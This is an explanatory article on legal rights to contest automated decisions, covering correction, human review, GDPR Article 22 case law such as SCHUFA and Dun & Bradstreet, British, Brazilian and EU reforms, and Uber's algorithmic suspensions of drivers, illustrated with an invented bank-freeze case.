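# Contesting automated decisions: fast correction, human review and the right to reach a person

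## What it means to contest an automated decision

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software produces, with or without human approval. Banks use them to grant loans and block payments, governments to award and stop benefits, and online platforms to remove posts and suspend accounts. Contesting one means challenging it and asking for a different outcome. Lawmakers support this mainly through two rights. A correction right requires the organisation to fix an error by a deadline, using either a person or a program. A human-review right requires it to put the decision before a person who can change it. Some laws and proposals add a right to reach a person, which guarantees a conversation with human staff, even if they cannot change anything.

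An invented case shows how far these remedies differ. Ruth Adeyemi is a self-employed gardener whose account normally takes in a few hundred euros at a time. On a Thursday afternoon a client pays her €6,400 for a large job, and within the hour she sends €5,000 of it to a supplier of paving stone. Criminals who use an account to pass on stolen funds produce the same pattern, so the bank's fraud filter gives her account a high score and freezes it. She has rent to pay on Monday. No employee has seen the case, so this is a solely automated decision, meaning one in which no human had real influence on the outcome.

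A correction right lets her demand the bank's record about her and dispute any errors in it. Suppose the score was high because the software had confused her with another Ruth Adeyemi on a list of suspected fraudsters. She uploads proof of identity, the software removes the match and rescores the account, and she has her money back on Friday without anyone at the bank reading what she sent. But if the record is accurate, and the money did come in and go out, she has nothing to correct and the right doesn't help her, however short its deadline.

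A right to human review helps when the record is accurate. Ruth sends the client's invoice and the supplier's receipt, and an employee with the power to lift the freeze reads them and lifts it. This may take two weeks, and it works only if there is meaningful human involvement, which means the reviewer has the information, time, skill and authority to reach a different result. An employee who sees only a score of 94 and a "confirm" button lacks the information and probably the time. Researchers have also measured automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong, in experiments on reviewers.

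If Ruth has only a right to reach a person, she gets through to an agent by phone on Thursday evening. The agent can tell her why her card has stopped working and which documents to send, but may have no power to do more.

None of these rights necessarily includes interim relief, which suspends or softens a decision's effect while a challenge is pending. It is what Ruth needs most by Monday. In her case, the bank would keep blocking large transfers but let the rent go through. Without interim relief, she may win her case after a two-week review and still fall behind on the rent.

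### Which errors a machine can recheck

Computer scientists have mostly studied a related problem called recourse, in which they assume that the decision was right and look for something the person could change to get a better one, such as paying off a debt before reapplying for a loan. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, instead assume that the decision may be wrong, and work out what evidence should, by the decision-maker's own standards, reverse it. Their model fits Ruth's case well. The bank wants to freeze the accounts that fraudsters use, but it cannot observe fraud directly, so it uses a statistical model to estimate the probability of fraud *p*(*x*) from recorded features *x* of the account. It freezes the account when *p*(*x*) > *τ*, where *τ* is a threshold the bank chooses.

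A data error is a false entry in *x*, such as the mix-up with the other Ruth Adeyemi. Once the entry is corrected, a machine can easily recheck the decision by running the same model again. If the answer changes, the bank would have to doubt its own model to keep the freeze on. Finding the false entry is harder, so Freiesleben and colleagues recommend letting people see the data an organisation used about them and test the model on altered inputs.

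An error of prediction occurs when the data are right but the model's conclusion from them is wrong. Suppose the bank trains a hundred models on the same data by the same procedure, all about equally accurate, and 70 of them would freeze Ruth's account while 30 would not. If the data warrant a freeze, 30 models are wrong, and otherwise 70 are. A model picked at random from the hundred therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her case. This assumes that the bank has no good reason to think its chosen model is better than the rest. Software can run this check without any input from Ruth, but someone still has to decide how much doubt is too much for a freeze.

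A model can also make the best possible use of every fact it has and still be wrong about a particular person, because the decisive fact is missing. Of a hundred accounts with Ruth's pattern of payments, ninety may belong to fraudsters. Hers is one of the other ten, but rerunning the model won't reveal that. Her invoice is what Freiesleben and colleagues call overruling evidence, like the drafts and version history that a student might produce against an accusation of cheating. They prove that deciding on the larger body of evidence produces no more wrong decisions on average, provided the predictions use that evidence optimally. The bank has no model trained on gardeners' invoices, so someone or something else must judge the new fact. This need not always be a person, since language models can now read an invoice and match it to a payment. But fraudsters contest freezes too, and their invoices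 look much like Ruth's. Freiesleben and colleagues assume that the customer and the bank both want the right answer, and they leave disputes between adversaries to later work.

Errors of rule are faults in the instruction itself. For example, the bank's policy might be to freeze large payments from abroad, but a programmer left out "from abroad", so the system freezes all large payments. Rerunning Ruth's case would apply the same faulty instruction and give the same result, so someone has to notice the fault first, often because a customer complained. Software can then apply the right rule to every past case in an afternoon. The threshold is also a rule. At *τ* = 0.8, the bank accepts that almost one in five customers just above the line are innocent, even if its model's probabilities are accurate. Ruth may think that too harsh, but rechecking her file won't resolve her objection to the bank's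 policy.

An explanation alone does not settle these matters. If the bank tells Ruth that it would not have frozen her account over a payment of €6,300, she may reasonably find this absurd. Freiesleben and colleagues show that when common kinds of explanation conflict with a sound intuition, this proves only that the model errs somewhere near her case. Most models do, and the freeze on her account could still be correct.

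### Three forms of a right to a human decision

When lawmakers have wanted someone to hear the affected person, they have usually asked for a human. *The right to human decision*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), distinguishes three forms of this right. A right to contest lets the machine decide, then gives the affected person a human reviewer. A right to opt out lets a person choose a human decision-maker instead of the machine. An exclusion bars machines from making a particular kind of decision at all.

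The forms place the burden on different people. Under a right to contest, Ruth's account stays frozen until she complains and a reviewer gets to her complaint. An opt-out would have required her to ask for human screening before that Thursday, when she had no reason to think about fraud filters, and no bank could have employees watch her payments as closely as software does. Opting out makes more sense for decisions that people see coming, such as those on housing or loan applications. The White House's *Human Alternatives, Consideration, and Fallback*, part of the 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called for convenient opt-outs that carry no penalty, because people often had to go through a cumbersome process to reach a human. An exclusion would require a bank employee to look at every flagged account before freezing it. It is the only one of the three that protects customers who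 never complain, but it is also the most expensive, and real fraudsters could empty their accounts while the alert waited in a queue.

According to the ICML paper, governments with authority over most of the world's population have endorsed some version of the right, including the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay. Much of this support is in unenforceable ethical guidelines. The legal scholar Aziz Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, observed that no jurisdiction had defined the right precisely. Shany (2023), in *From digital rights to international human rights*, still found laws differing over which decisions the right covers, how much a human must do, and whether it works as a ban, an opt-out or an appeal. The line between a human decision and a machine's is also often unclear, according to the ICML paper,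 and this difficulty will grow as people and software increasingly decide together.

### What the human is for

Each of these rights puts a human in the loop, meaning a person who takes part in the decision process before or after the software produces its result. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list nine roles that person might fill and complain that lawmakers rarely say which one they intend.

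The corrective role comes closest to what Ruth needs. A reviewer may need different skills to catch a factual mistake, to adapt a sensible general result to an unusual case, and to counter a bias, for instance if the filter froze accounts with foreign names more often than their owners' conduct warranted. AlgoSoc's *Interactive workshop* (2025), an account of an event run by two Dutch doctoral researchers, reports that participants studied one health care system and one welfare system. They doubted that the human overseers could recognise unfairness, because the developers had built both systems on the overseers' own biased intuitions.

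A human can also give reasons, which Crootof and colleagues call the justificatory role. Ruth can answer "The money left within an hour" but not a score of 94. They cite a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Ezra Waldman in which people saw decisions as less legitimate as AI became more involved, though the source of the data mattered far more than who or what decided.

Another argument for human involvement is about dignity. In its strong version, being judged by a machine is degrading in itself, and having a human judge is enough to fix this. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *A Right to a Human-to-Human Interaction* gives one reason for this view. The power to decide someone's fate implies higher rank, so an automated judgment can suggest that machines stand above people. In the weaker version, which Crootof and colleagues think may be more palatable, a human protects dignity only by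 doing something useful, such as listening to Ruth's side or letting her challenge the result.

The remaining roles often serve somebody other than the affected person. In the resilience role, an employee can switch the filter off if it freezes half the accounts in a city. In the friction role, a human slows the process, which limits how much harm software can do in an hour. An accountable human answers for the result, but this can leave a junior employee to take the blame for a system that others designed. The researcher M.C. Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A "stand-in" shows that regulators have done something, and a "warm body" preserves a human job. A human can also be an interface, translating between the customer and the system. The telephone agent does this for Ruth, and a right to reach a person may secure only this kind of help.

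If a law requires only that a human be involved, an organisation can comply with the least useful kind of involvement. Crootof and colleagues also warn that adding a person changes the whole system, sometimes for the worse, as when human slowness and bias cancel out the software's speed and consistency. According to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024), Huq would replace the requirement for a human with a requirement for a better decision, whether a person or a machine makes it.

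### From a French law to a European right

Europe's version of the right dates from 1978, when France's *Act 78-17 on Data Processing, Data Files and Individual Liberties* forbade any public or private decision appraising a person's conduct that rested solely on automatic processing describing that person's profile or personality. According to the translation in Bygrave (2000), *Minding the machine*, court decisions of this kind could not rest on such processing at all. The Act also entitled everyone, in the same translation, to know and dispute the data and logic behind automated results used against them.

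Only a few countries followed before the European Union's 1995 Data Protection Directive required all member states to do so. Article 15 gave people a right not to be subject to decisions with legal or other significant effects that rested solely on automated processing intended to evaluate such things as creditworthiness, reliability or conduct. Bygrave finds two worries in the European Commission's drafting papers. In 1990 the Commission feared that institutions would decide on the strength of a person's "data shadow", leaving the person no influence over the outcome. In 1992 it added that a machine's result looks so objective that a human decision-maker may give it too much weight. That second worry also counts against human review as a remedy, since a reviewer can over-trust the machine as easily as anyone. For lending, the 1992 commentary suggested a compromise. A bank could approve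 loans automatically, but after a bad score it might withhold its final answer until it had made a "flesh and blood" study of the case.

The scope of Article 15 depended on the word "solely". Read literally, the word would exclude every decision, because humans write the programs. Bygrave proposed asking whether a person had exercised real influence on the outcome, so that a bank could not escape the article by putting an employee's name on a result that nobody had assessed. The British definition now in force is similar and covers decisions with "no meaningful human involvement", as *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) reports.

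Article 15 achieved little. It applied only if four conditions were all met (a decision, a significant effect, sole reliance on automation, and an evaluation of personal aspects), and Bygrave compared it to a house of cards. Even after a successful objection, the organisation only had to review its criteria critically, not change them. Courts and regulators seldom applied the provision, and *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) confirms that it was little used in practice. Its successor, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation of 2016, adds an express right to human intervention in some cases.

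### Reading contest and overturn rates

Organisations that let people contest decisions often publish their overturn rate, the share of challenged decisions that they reverse. This figure means little without the contest rate, the share of adverse decisions that people challenge. Suppose two banks each freeze 10,000 accounts in a year, 1,000 of them wrongly, and reverse only wrongful freezes.

| | Bank A | Bank B |
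|---|---|---|
| Accounts frozen | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Frozen wrongly | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Customers who contest | 100 | 2,000 |
| Contest rate | 1% | 20% |
| Freezes reversed | 60 | 600 |
| Overturn rate | 60% | 30% |
| Wronged customers who get their account back | 6% | 60% |

Bank A has twice the overturn rate but helps a tenth as many people. The last row is the contest rate times the overturn rate, divided by the error rate, which for Bank A is 0.01 × 0.60 ÷ 0.10 = 0.06. Bank A gets 10% of its freezes wrong, but its overturn rate is 60% because the few customers who persist with a complaint mostly have a good one.

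A low overturn rate is just as hard to interpret. The bank may decide well, or its reviewers may confirm whatever the software produced. Outsiders almost never know the error rate, so to tell these apart, someone has to properly investigate a random sample of freezes, including those that nobody contested. Neither rate accounts for delay, so a reversal after three months counts the same as one the next day.

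The contest and overturn rates also don't measure systemic correction, which means fixing an error for everyone it affected, including those who never complained. Suppose one of Bank A's 60 reversals exposes the fault that confused Ruth with her namesake, and the same fault froze the accounts of 400 customers who never complained. If the bank unfreezes all 400 accounts, it has helped 460 of its 1,000 wronged customers, but both rates stay the same.

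## The European and British right to human intervention

Ruth Adeyemi's bank must comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Whether she can demand a human reviewer depends on Article 22, which covers only some automated decisions.

### Which decisions Article 22 covers

The DPO Centre's *Article 22* reproduces the article, which covers a decision about a person that rests solely on automated processing and that has legal effects or "similarly significantly affects" them. The processing may include profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate traits such as reliability. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online loan application as an example of a significant effect. A frozen account in the week the rent is due should qualify too. No employee looked at Ruth's case.

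An organisation may still leave such a decision to software if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. If the decision uses sensitive data, such as data about health or religion, the organisation needs either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

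Ruth's bank could hardly claim that she consented to the freeze. It might argue that the freeze was necessary for its contract with her, because it cannot run current accounts without instant fraud checks, or it might rely on a national law against fraud. Its choice affects what she can ask for, because Article 22 lists minimum safeguards for decisions that rest on a contract or on consent but leaves the safeguards to the legislature when a law authorises the decision. PANELFIT's *Right to obtain human intervention on the part of the controller*, guidance from an EU-funded project, argues that such a law should contain at least the same safeguards.

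Lawyers long disagreed about whether Article 22 forbids these decisions or only lets people object to them. Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler stressed that the answer matters greatly to both the people affected and the organisations (*Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making*, 2022). If people can only object, a bank may automate any of these decisions and deal with the few customers who complain. If the article is a prohibition, the bank breaks the law whenever it automates one outside the three exceptions, even if nobody notices. The Court of Justice of the EU chose the prohibition reading in *Case C‑634/21* (2023), so the article also protects people who never contest a decision, though only where none of the exceptions applies.

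### What Ruth can ask for, and how soon

When the decision rests on a contract or on consent, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Sarra (2020), in *Put Dialectics into the Machine*, argues that contesting is more than getting a human to intervene or objecting to the result, and that organisations should design their systems from the start so that people can contest the output. For Ruth, human intervention means that her file goes to an employee. She expresses her point of view by sending the invoice and explaining why the money left so quickly. Contesting the freeze means claiming that it was wrong and expecting an answer.

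Article 22 does not apply if a human took a real part in the decision. If an employee had spent two minutes weighing her payments before freezing the account, she would have no right under the article to a review. An organisation can therefore avoid the duty to review by having a person weigh each case before the decision, even if that person's judgment is no better than the software's.

The GDPR's correction right, in Article 16, has no such condition. Anyone can require an organisation to correct inaccurate data about them "without undue delay" and to fill in incomplete data, whether a person or a program used the data to decide. Ruth could use this right to make the bank separate her from her namesake on the list of suspected fraudsters, and the bank may let a program make the correction. Article 16 does not itself oblige the bank to decide again, but a bank that kept the freeze after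 deleting the reason for it would have trouble defending itself.

Under Article 12, the organisation must tell the person within one month what action it has taken on either kind of request, though it may take two more months if requests are complex or numerous. If it refuses to act, it must give its reasons within the first month and mention the right to complain to a regulator. But neither article sets a deadline for a human reviewer's decision. The bank could reply on the thirtieth day that it has passed Ruth's file to a specialist team. A regulator might well object that this is not yet action, but by then she would have missed a rent payment.

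Article 18 of the GDPR provides something close to interim relief. If Ruth disputes the accuracy of her data, she can ask the bank to stop using them while it checks. The bank can still use the data in some cases, such as to protect other people's rights, and the article doesn't help her if she accepts the data and disputes only the conclusion the bank drew from them.

| | Correcting data (Article 16) | Contesting a decision (Article 22) |
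|---|---|---|
| Covers | Any inaccurate or incomplete personal data | Solely automated decisions with significant effects |
| Who must act | A person or a program | A person |
| Time limit | Without undue delay; reply within one month, or three in complex cases | Same reply period; no date for the review itself |
| While the request is pending | Person can ask the organisation to stop using disputed data | Decision stays in force |
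| Result | A corrected record | A second look, with any outcome |

### When a credit score is the decision

The 2023 judgment on Article 22 came from a dispute about SCHUFA, a private German agency that uses personal data to predict how likely people are to pay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a person the Court calls OQ after getting a poor score from SCHUFA. OQ asked the agency how it had arrived at the score and demanded that it delete entries OQ thought were wrong. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the weights as a trade secret. The regulator in the state of Hesse declined to intervene, and OQ sued.

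SCHUFA argued that it had made no decision, since any harm came from the lender's independent decision. The Court rejected this, as the National Law Review reports. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when making, carrying out or ending a contract. Otherwise the law would have a gap, because the duties under Article 22 would fall only on the lender, which could not meet them without the agency's knowledge of how the score was calculated.

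The SCHUFA judgment changed what "solely" can mean. Under Lee Bygrave's older test, a decision was not solely automated if a human had exercised real influence on the outcome, and a loan officer who signs every refusal might seem to meet that condition. A court can now look one step earlier, at the credit score. If a poor score almost always leads to refusal, the score is itself the decision, and nobody at the credit agency considered the applicant.

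The Court did not define "strongly". A lender that rejects 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores surely meets the test, but one that rejects 60 after looking at payslips may not. The ruling also complicates the right to human intervention. Article 22 requires the organisation that took the decision to provide the reviewer. Under the ruling, that is the agency, whose employees can change a score but cannot grant a loan, so applicants may need to persuade both the agency and the lender.

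The Court left German judges to decide whether national law offered an exception, according to *ECJ rules on Schufa scoring* (2023) by the law firm Heuking. Heuking also reports that the Court ruled the same day that private credit agencies should not store data about people's release from remaining debts for longer than the public insolvency register does. This second ruling may have helped more people than any reviewer could. Once an agency shortens its storage period, the old entry disappears without case-by-case review for everyone it affected, including people who never knew it was there.

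### An explanation that lets people argue back

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Malta's data protection regulator, the IDPC, puts the cost of the contract at €10 a month. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the customer asked for the logic behind the assessment in order to understand the calculation and, if necessary, correct it. In a final ruling, an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by not giving meaningful information. When the customer tried to enforce the ruling, a dispute began over how much information was enough, and a Vienna court referred the question to the Court of Justice.

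In *Case C‑203/22* (2025), the Court ruled that the organisation must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to the person's data. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because most people could not understand it. The Court suggested that an organisation might tell people how much a change in their data would have changed the result. Taylor Wessing summarises the ruling as requiring detailed information on "data and formulas", which goes further than the Court, which emphasised what an ordinary person can follow.

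The explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision, according to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU's press release on the case. A good explanation also lets people know whether to use Article 16 or challenge the decision itself. A "what if" explanation may not be enough for that choice. Ruth would learn from it that a payment of €6,300 would have gone through, but not whether the filter had mistaken her for someone else.

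Companies often respond to such requests by claiming trade secrecy. Under the ruling, a company that does so must submit the information to the regulator or court, which weighs both sides' interests, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025). Austria had a provision that generally denied access when a trade secret was at stake, and the legal blog datenschutz notizen reports that the Court found it incompatible with EU law.

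The right to this explanation depends on Article 22, so the word "solely" limits it as well. The law firm Arthur Cox points out that the customer's case counted as an automated decision under SCHUFA because the operator had drawn strongly on someone else's assessment. The German reference took from October 2021 to December 2023, and the Austrian one from February 2022 to February 2025. The national courts still had to apply the answers, so neither applicant yet had a final result. The judgments improve the position of later applicants but came far too late for the customer who needed a phone.

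### What counts as a human

European regulators need a test of meaningful human involvement to decide whether a person's taking part before a decision takes the case out of Article 22, and whether a later review satisfies the article. Under the approach that the EU's data protection authorities adopted before the GDPR took effect, and that PANELFIT repeats, the reviewer must have the authority and ability to change the decision and must assess all the relevant data, including anything new the affected person submits. PANELFIT adds that the reviewer should be qualified to catch biases that a machine may introduce.

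An employee who sees only a score of 94 and a "confirm" button fails this test. If she confirms the freeze, the decision still counts as solely automated in law, and Ruth keeps her right to a proper review.

In 2025 the Dutch data protection authority consulted on practical tools to help organisations meet this standard. It considered reviewers' working conditions as well as their formal powers, because an employee who is short of time or faced with a confusing screen may just follow the software. In April 2026 it issued a draft on how to explain automated decisions. Britain's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, has asked in its guidance on AI that reviewers weigh a recommendation instead of applying it routinely, and have the authority and competence to go against it.

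These tests all concern the review process and whether the reviewer could have reached a different result. A low overturn rate cannot show this either way, so an inspector would have to look at what reviewers see, how many minutes they get per case and what happens to those who often disagree. Experiments on reviewers suggest that these things are worth checking.

### Britain permits more and promises safeguards

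The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but Parliament replaced the British version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new Articles 22A to 22D, an organisation may let software alone take a significant decision on almost any legal ground that allows it to process the data, including its own legitimate interests. It no longer has to show that the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by a specific law or based on the person's explicit consent. Those stricter conditions now apply mainly to sensitive data.

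In exchange, the Act attaches the same safeguards to every such decision, whatever the legal ground. The organisation must inform the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. This improves on the EU text in one respect, because the EU text leaves the safeguards to the legislature when a law authorises the decision. Ruth, as a customer of a British bank, would not have to work out which exception the bank was relying on.

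Anyone applying the Act's test of "no meaningful human involvement" must consider how far the decision came about through profiling. This resembles the approach in SCHUFA, which does not bind British courts because the Court of Justice delivered it after the UK had left the EU. Ministers can settle doubtful cases by regulation. They could use that power to close loopholes, but they could also open one, for instance by declaring a brief glance at a screen to be meaningful involvement.

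British law once set a deadline for reviewing a narrow class of automated decisions. Under section 14 of the Data Protection Act 2018, a person subject to a solely automated decision authorised by law had a month to ask the organisation to reconsider it or make a new decision with human involvement. The organisation then had to consider the request, comply and report the outcome within the GDPR's ordinary reply period. The 2025 Act replaced the article on which section 14 depended. Its new complaints procedure requires organisations to acknowledge a data protection complaint within 30 days and then respond without undue delay, but it sets no fixed deadline for the response.

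Whether Britain benefited from the change depends on how many people contest decisions. The EU's prohibition restrains organisations before anyone complains, whereas the British safeguards begin to work when the affected person uses them. At a contest rate of 1%, as at Bank A in the earlier example, 99 of every 100 people with an adverse decision get only a notice that they have a right to human intervention. Supporters of the British approach can answer that the EU's exceptions were already wide, and that a prohibition does little good if regulators seldom enforce it.

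### Brazil keeps the review and drops the human

Brazil's 2018 general data protection law, the LGPD, originally entitled people to have a natural person review solely automated decisions about them. President Michel Temer removed the words "by a natural person" through a provisional measure that December. In 2019 Congress tried to restore human review, leaving its scope to the new data protection authority, but President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed that clause and the veto stood. The government said that compulsory human review would make many companies' business plans unworkable, especially those of start-ups, and would reduce the supply of consumer credit by hampering credit analysis.

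Brazilians therefore have a right to review, but no guarantee that a person will carry it out. On request, organisations must also clearly explain the criteria they used. If an organisation withholds this information as a trade secret, the authority can audit the system for discrimination.

This can be enough for a data error, such as confusing Ruth with her namesake. But a company could also rerun the same model on the same data and call that a review, unless the authority or a court demanded more. The LGPD does not require the review to consider anything new, such as an invoice, but the value of the Brazilian right depends on whether it does.

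### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The Commission's version would replace the article's opening statement of a person's right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a list of the conditions under which organisations may take them. It would also let an automated decision count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it.

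The second change matters more in practice than its length suggests. A lender could almost always employ people to read loan applications, so on a strict reading of "necessary", automation fails the test and the lender needs the applicant's explicit consent or a law that authorises the automation. The Commission's wording rules out that argument. Writing for the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi), Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) objected in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* that automation could become lawful simply because a company had built its business model around it. The Commission presented the package as legal clarification that would preserve existing standards of protection. Companies do have a case for certainty, since a lender that cannot tell whether its main process is lawful may keep a token human reviewer who benefits nobody.

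In the Council of the EU, where the member states negotiate, the February draft dropped the changes to the structure of Article 22, and EDRi welcomed this in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). In April a softer amendment returned at the request of several governments. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note explaining the April draft, presents the amendment as preserving the prohibition and its limited exceptions. But the accompanying recital, a passage in the preamble that guides interpretation, kept the Commission's point that, for contracts, an organisation need not show that only software could have taken the decision. The governments had restored the form of the right but kept much of the new room for automation. The clarification about contracts was still in the June draft, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament*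 (2026).

The same package would affect the right to an explanation. Under the Commission's proposal, organisations could charge for or refuse access requests from people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. That wording is worrying for people like the Austrian customer, who wanted the information to dispute a refusal. The Council's drafts would instead require the organisation to show abusive intention. The June draft gives requests made to harm court proceedings as one example. Much would depend on whether a company could say this of a customer who was preparing to sue it.

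*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against. Germany had wanted the effects assessed first. The European Parliament has not yet agreed its position, which Rudl expects in February, and its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the GDPR part, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. Negotiations between the two can begin only once Parliament has a position, so the EU will miss the end-of-2026 target that its heads of government set in March. Until any change takes effect, the 2016 wording of Article 22 applies, as the Court has interpreted it.

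### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places duties on those who build and use AI systems in areas it classes as high-risk, including recruitment, creditworthiness and access to public benefits. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Organisations that use the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

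These duties resemble the regulators' test of a meaningful reviewer, but they serve a different purpose. Article 14 gives the affected person no right to request anything. Someone overseeing a recruitment system could override it a hundred times in a year without hearing from a rejected applicant.

Article 86 gives the person a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It applies to decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output and that have legal or similarly significant effects. The decision need not be based solely on that output, so a loan applicant refused by a human officer who properly considered an AI's assessment can ask for an explanation under Article 86, but not under Article 22. Article 86 doesn't entitle the applicant to a new decision or a reviewer, and it applies only where other EU law does not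 already provide the same right.

Most of this does not apply yet. The AI part of the Digital Omnibus passed separately and is in force, and it moved the high-risk obligations, as the French news site Clubic reports. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit, and from August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Ruth will probably gain nothing on either date, because the Act's entry on creditworthiness expressly excludes systems that detect financial fraud, so the filter that froze her account would not count as high-risk under it.

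## Uber's automatic suspensions and the laws on dismissal by software

Uber drivers find passengers through the company's app, so a driver stops earning there as soon as Uber blocks their account. Between 2018 and 2022, software did much of the blocking. The drivers' challenges led to a court ruling on when a staff review is only a formality and, in August 2026, to a fine of €824,990,000, the largest so far for breaching Article 22 of the GDPR.

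### How drivers lost their accounts

Uber's software monitored drivers' behaviour and customer ratings, and treated some patterns as signs of fraud. According to Reuters, these included unnecessary detours that raised the fare and trips that drivers seemed to have accepted without meaning to complete them. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) describes another pattern, a run of cancellations in a short time, which could suggest "cancellation fraud". An honest driver can produce any of these patterns. For example, roadworks may force a detour, and a driver may have to cancel trips because passengers are waiting in the wrong place.

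Suspected fraud led to a temporary suspension. So could a low rating, and a rating that stayed low could end the account for good.

Uber had a longer procedure for permanently removing drivers for fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account of the litigation, software called ERAF looked for fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of Uber's operational risk team then made the final decision. Internal protocols required them to consider facts besides the software's findings. Both had to agree, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021*.

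| Reason | Loss of account | Uber's account | Finding of the Dutch regulator or court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected fraud | Temporary | Usually brief | Software alone decided |
| Fraud | Permanent | Two employees decided | Software alone decided for three of the four drivers who sued |
| Low ratings | Temporary or permanent | Permanent removal was never automated | Software alone decided, sometimes permanently |

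Uber says that its policies gave drivers a chance to dispute suspensions, but it told the four drivers who later sued over permanent removal for fraud that its decision was final and that it would not reactivate their accounts. Three of the four messages did not specify what the driver had done, so those drivers had no specific allegation to answer. They turned to the GDPR to find out.

### Was the staff review real?

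In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court rejected the four drivers' claim that software had removed them. The reason was largely procedural, according to *The Ola & Uber judgments* (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021). Dutch civil courts treat a statement as proven if the other side does not contest it, and the drivers had not contested Uber's description of its risk team. The court concluded that people had made the decisions, so Uber did not have to explain its algorithm. The court did order Uber to share data it had used to suspend two of the drivers, Vice reported, but awarded no damages.

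In a related case that month, the court found that Uber's rival Ola had made automated decisions when its system deducted money from drivers for rides it classed as invalid. Ola had to disclose the main criteria and the role of each. Drivers had a better claim to an explanation when Ola deducted money than when they lost their Uber account, because Uber had involved employees in the decision.

Another group of drivers won by default in April 2021 because Uber did not contest the case. The same court ordered Uber to reinstate the drivers, who said its software had wrongly flagged them for fraud. One complaint concerned irregular trips and another the use of software to manipulate the driver app, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). ITPro's *Uber ordered to reinstate drivers fired by its algorithm* puts the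 penalty at €5,000 a day, up to €150,000. The court heard only the drivers' side, so the judgment is weak evidence about how often Uber's software was wrong.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's human review on 4 April 2023 and ruled for three of the four drivers. Uber's privacy statement described the deactivation of users caught in fraud as an automated decision, and Uber did not name any specific conduct in its messages to drivers. Uber said that its risk team in Kraków, Poland, had investigated every case by hand, but the court found no proof that this was "much more than a purely symbolic act". According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court also had no examples or figures showing that the team contacted drivers after a temporary block and used the conversation to decide whether to remove them.

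The fourth driver lost because Uber had interviewed the driver before the removal, which nobody disputed. The court thought the interview made genuine human involvement plausible. An interview can bring out facts that the software never recorded, such as the reason for a detour, and that two employees couldn't discover by reading the same file. But it doesn't prove that the interviewer was willing to change the outcome, and a company might satisfy a court with a short call made after it had already decided.

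The district court and the appeal court differed mainly over who had to prove what. In 2021 the district court treated the drivers' silence as agreement with Uber's description of its procedure. In 2023 the appeal court ruled against Uber because Uber could not show what its reviewers had contributed. The second approach is more practical, since a driver in London has no way to know what an employee in Kraków did with a file.

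The appeal court ordered Uber to tell the three drivers which factors it had considered and how much weight each had carried, at an aggregate level. Uber had refused, arguing that the information would help fraudsters and competitors. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) reports that the court held that trade secrets could not justify withholding everything, because Uber could protect them by disclosing only part of the information.

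Metikoš considers the ruling only a partial victory for people who want an explanation, because it leaves out decisions that people make with an algorithm's help. Metikoš prefers the 2020 position of Austria's data protection authority, which granted an explanation of a decision that was not fully automated.

Uber's response to the order was slow and incomplete. In October 2023 the district court found that it had still not given two drivers, one from the UK and one from Portugal, meaningful information about the automated part of the decision. Uber had mostly sent them more details about the human review, which the appeal court had already dismissed as symbolic, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* by the App Drivers and Couriers Union (ADCU), which had supported the drivers' case. The penalty was €4,000 for each day of delay and had reached €584,000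 for 146 days. The judge refused to cap it and suggested that Uber might be withholding information to keep its business model private. Uber had explained a third driver's removal well enough, according to Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers*.

### The French complaint and the Dutch fine

In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, made a separate complaint to France's data protection authority, the CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam, so the Dutch authority took over the case and began investigating in April 2021, according to Taylor Wessing. The complaint led to a €10 million fine in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly, and a €290 million fine in July 2024 for transferring their data to the United States.

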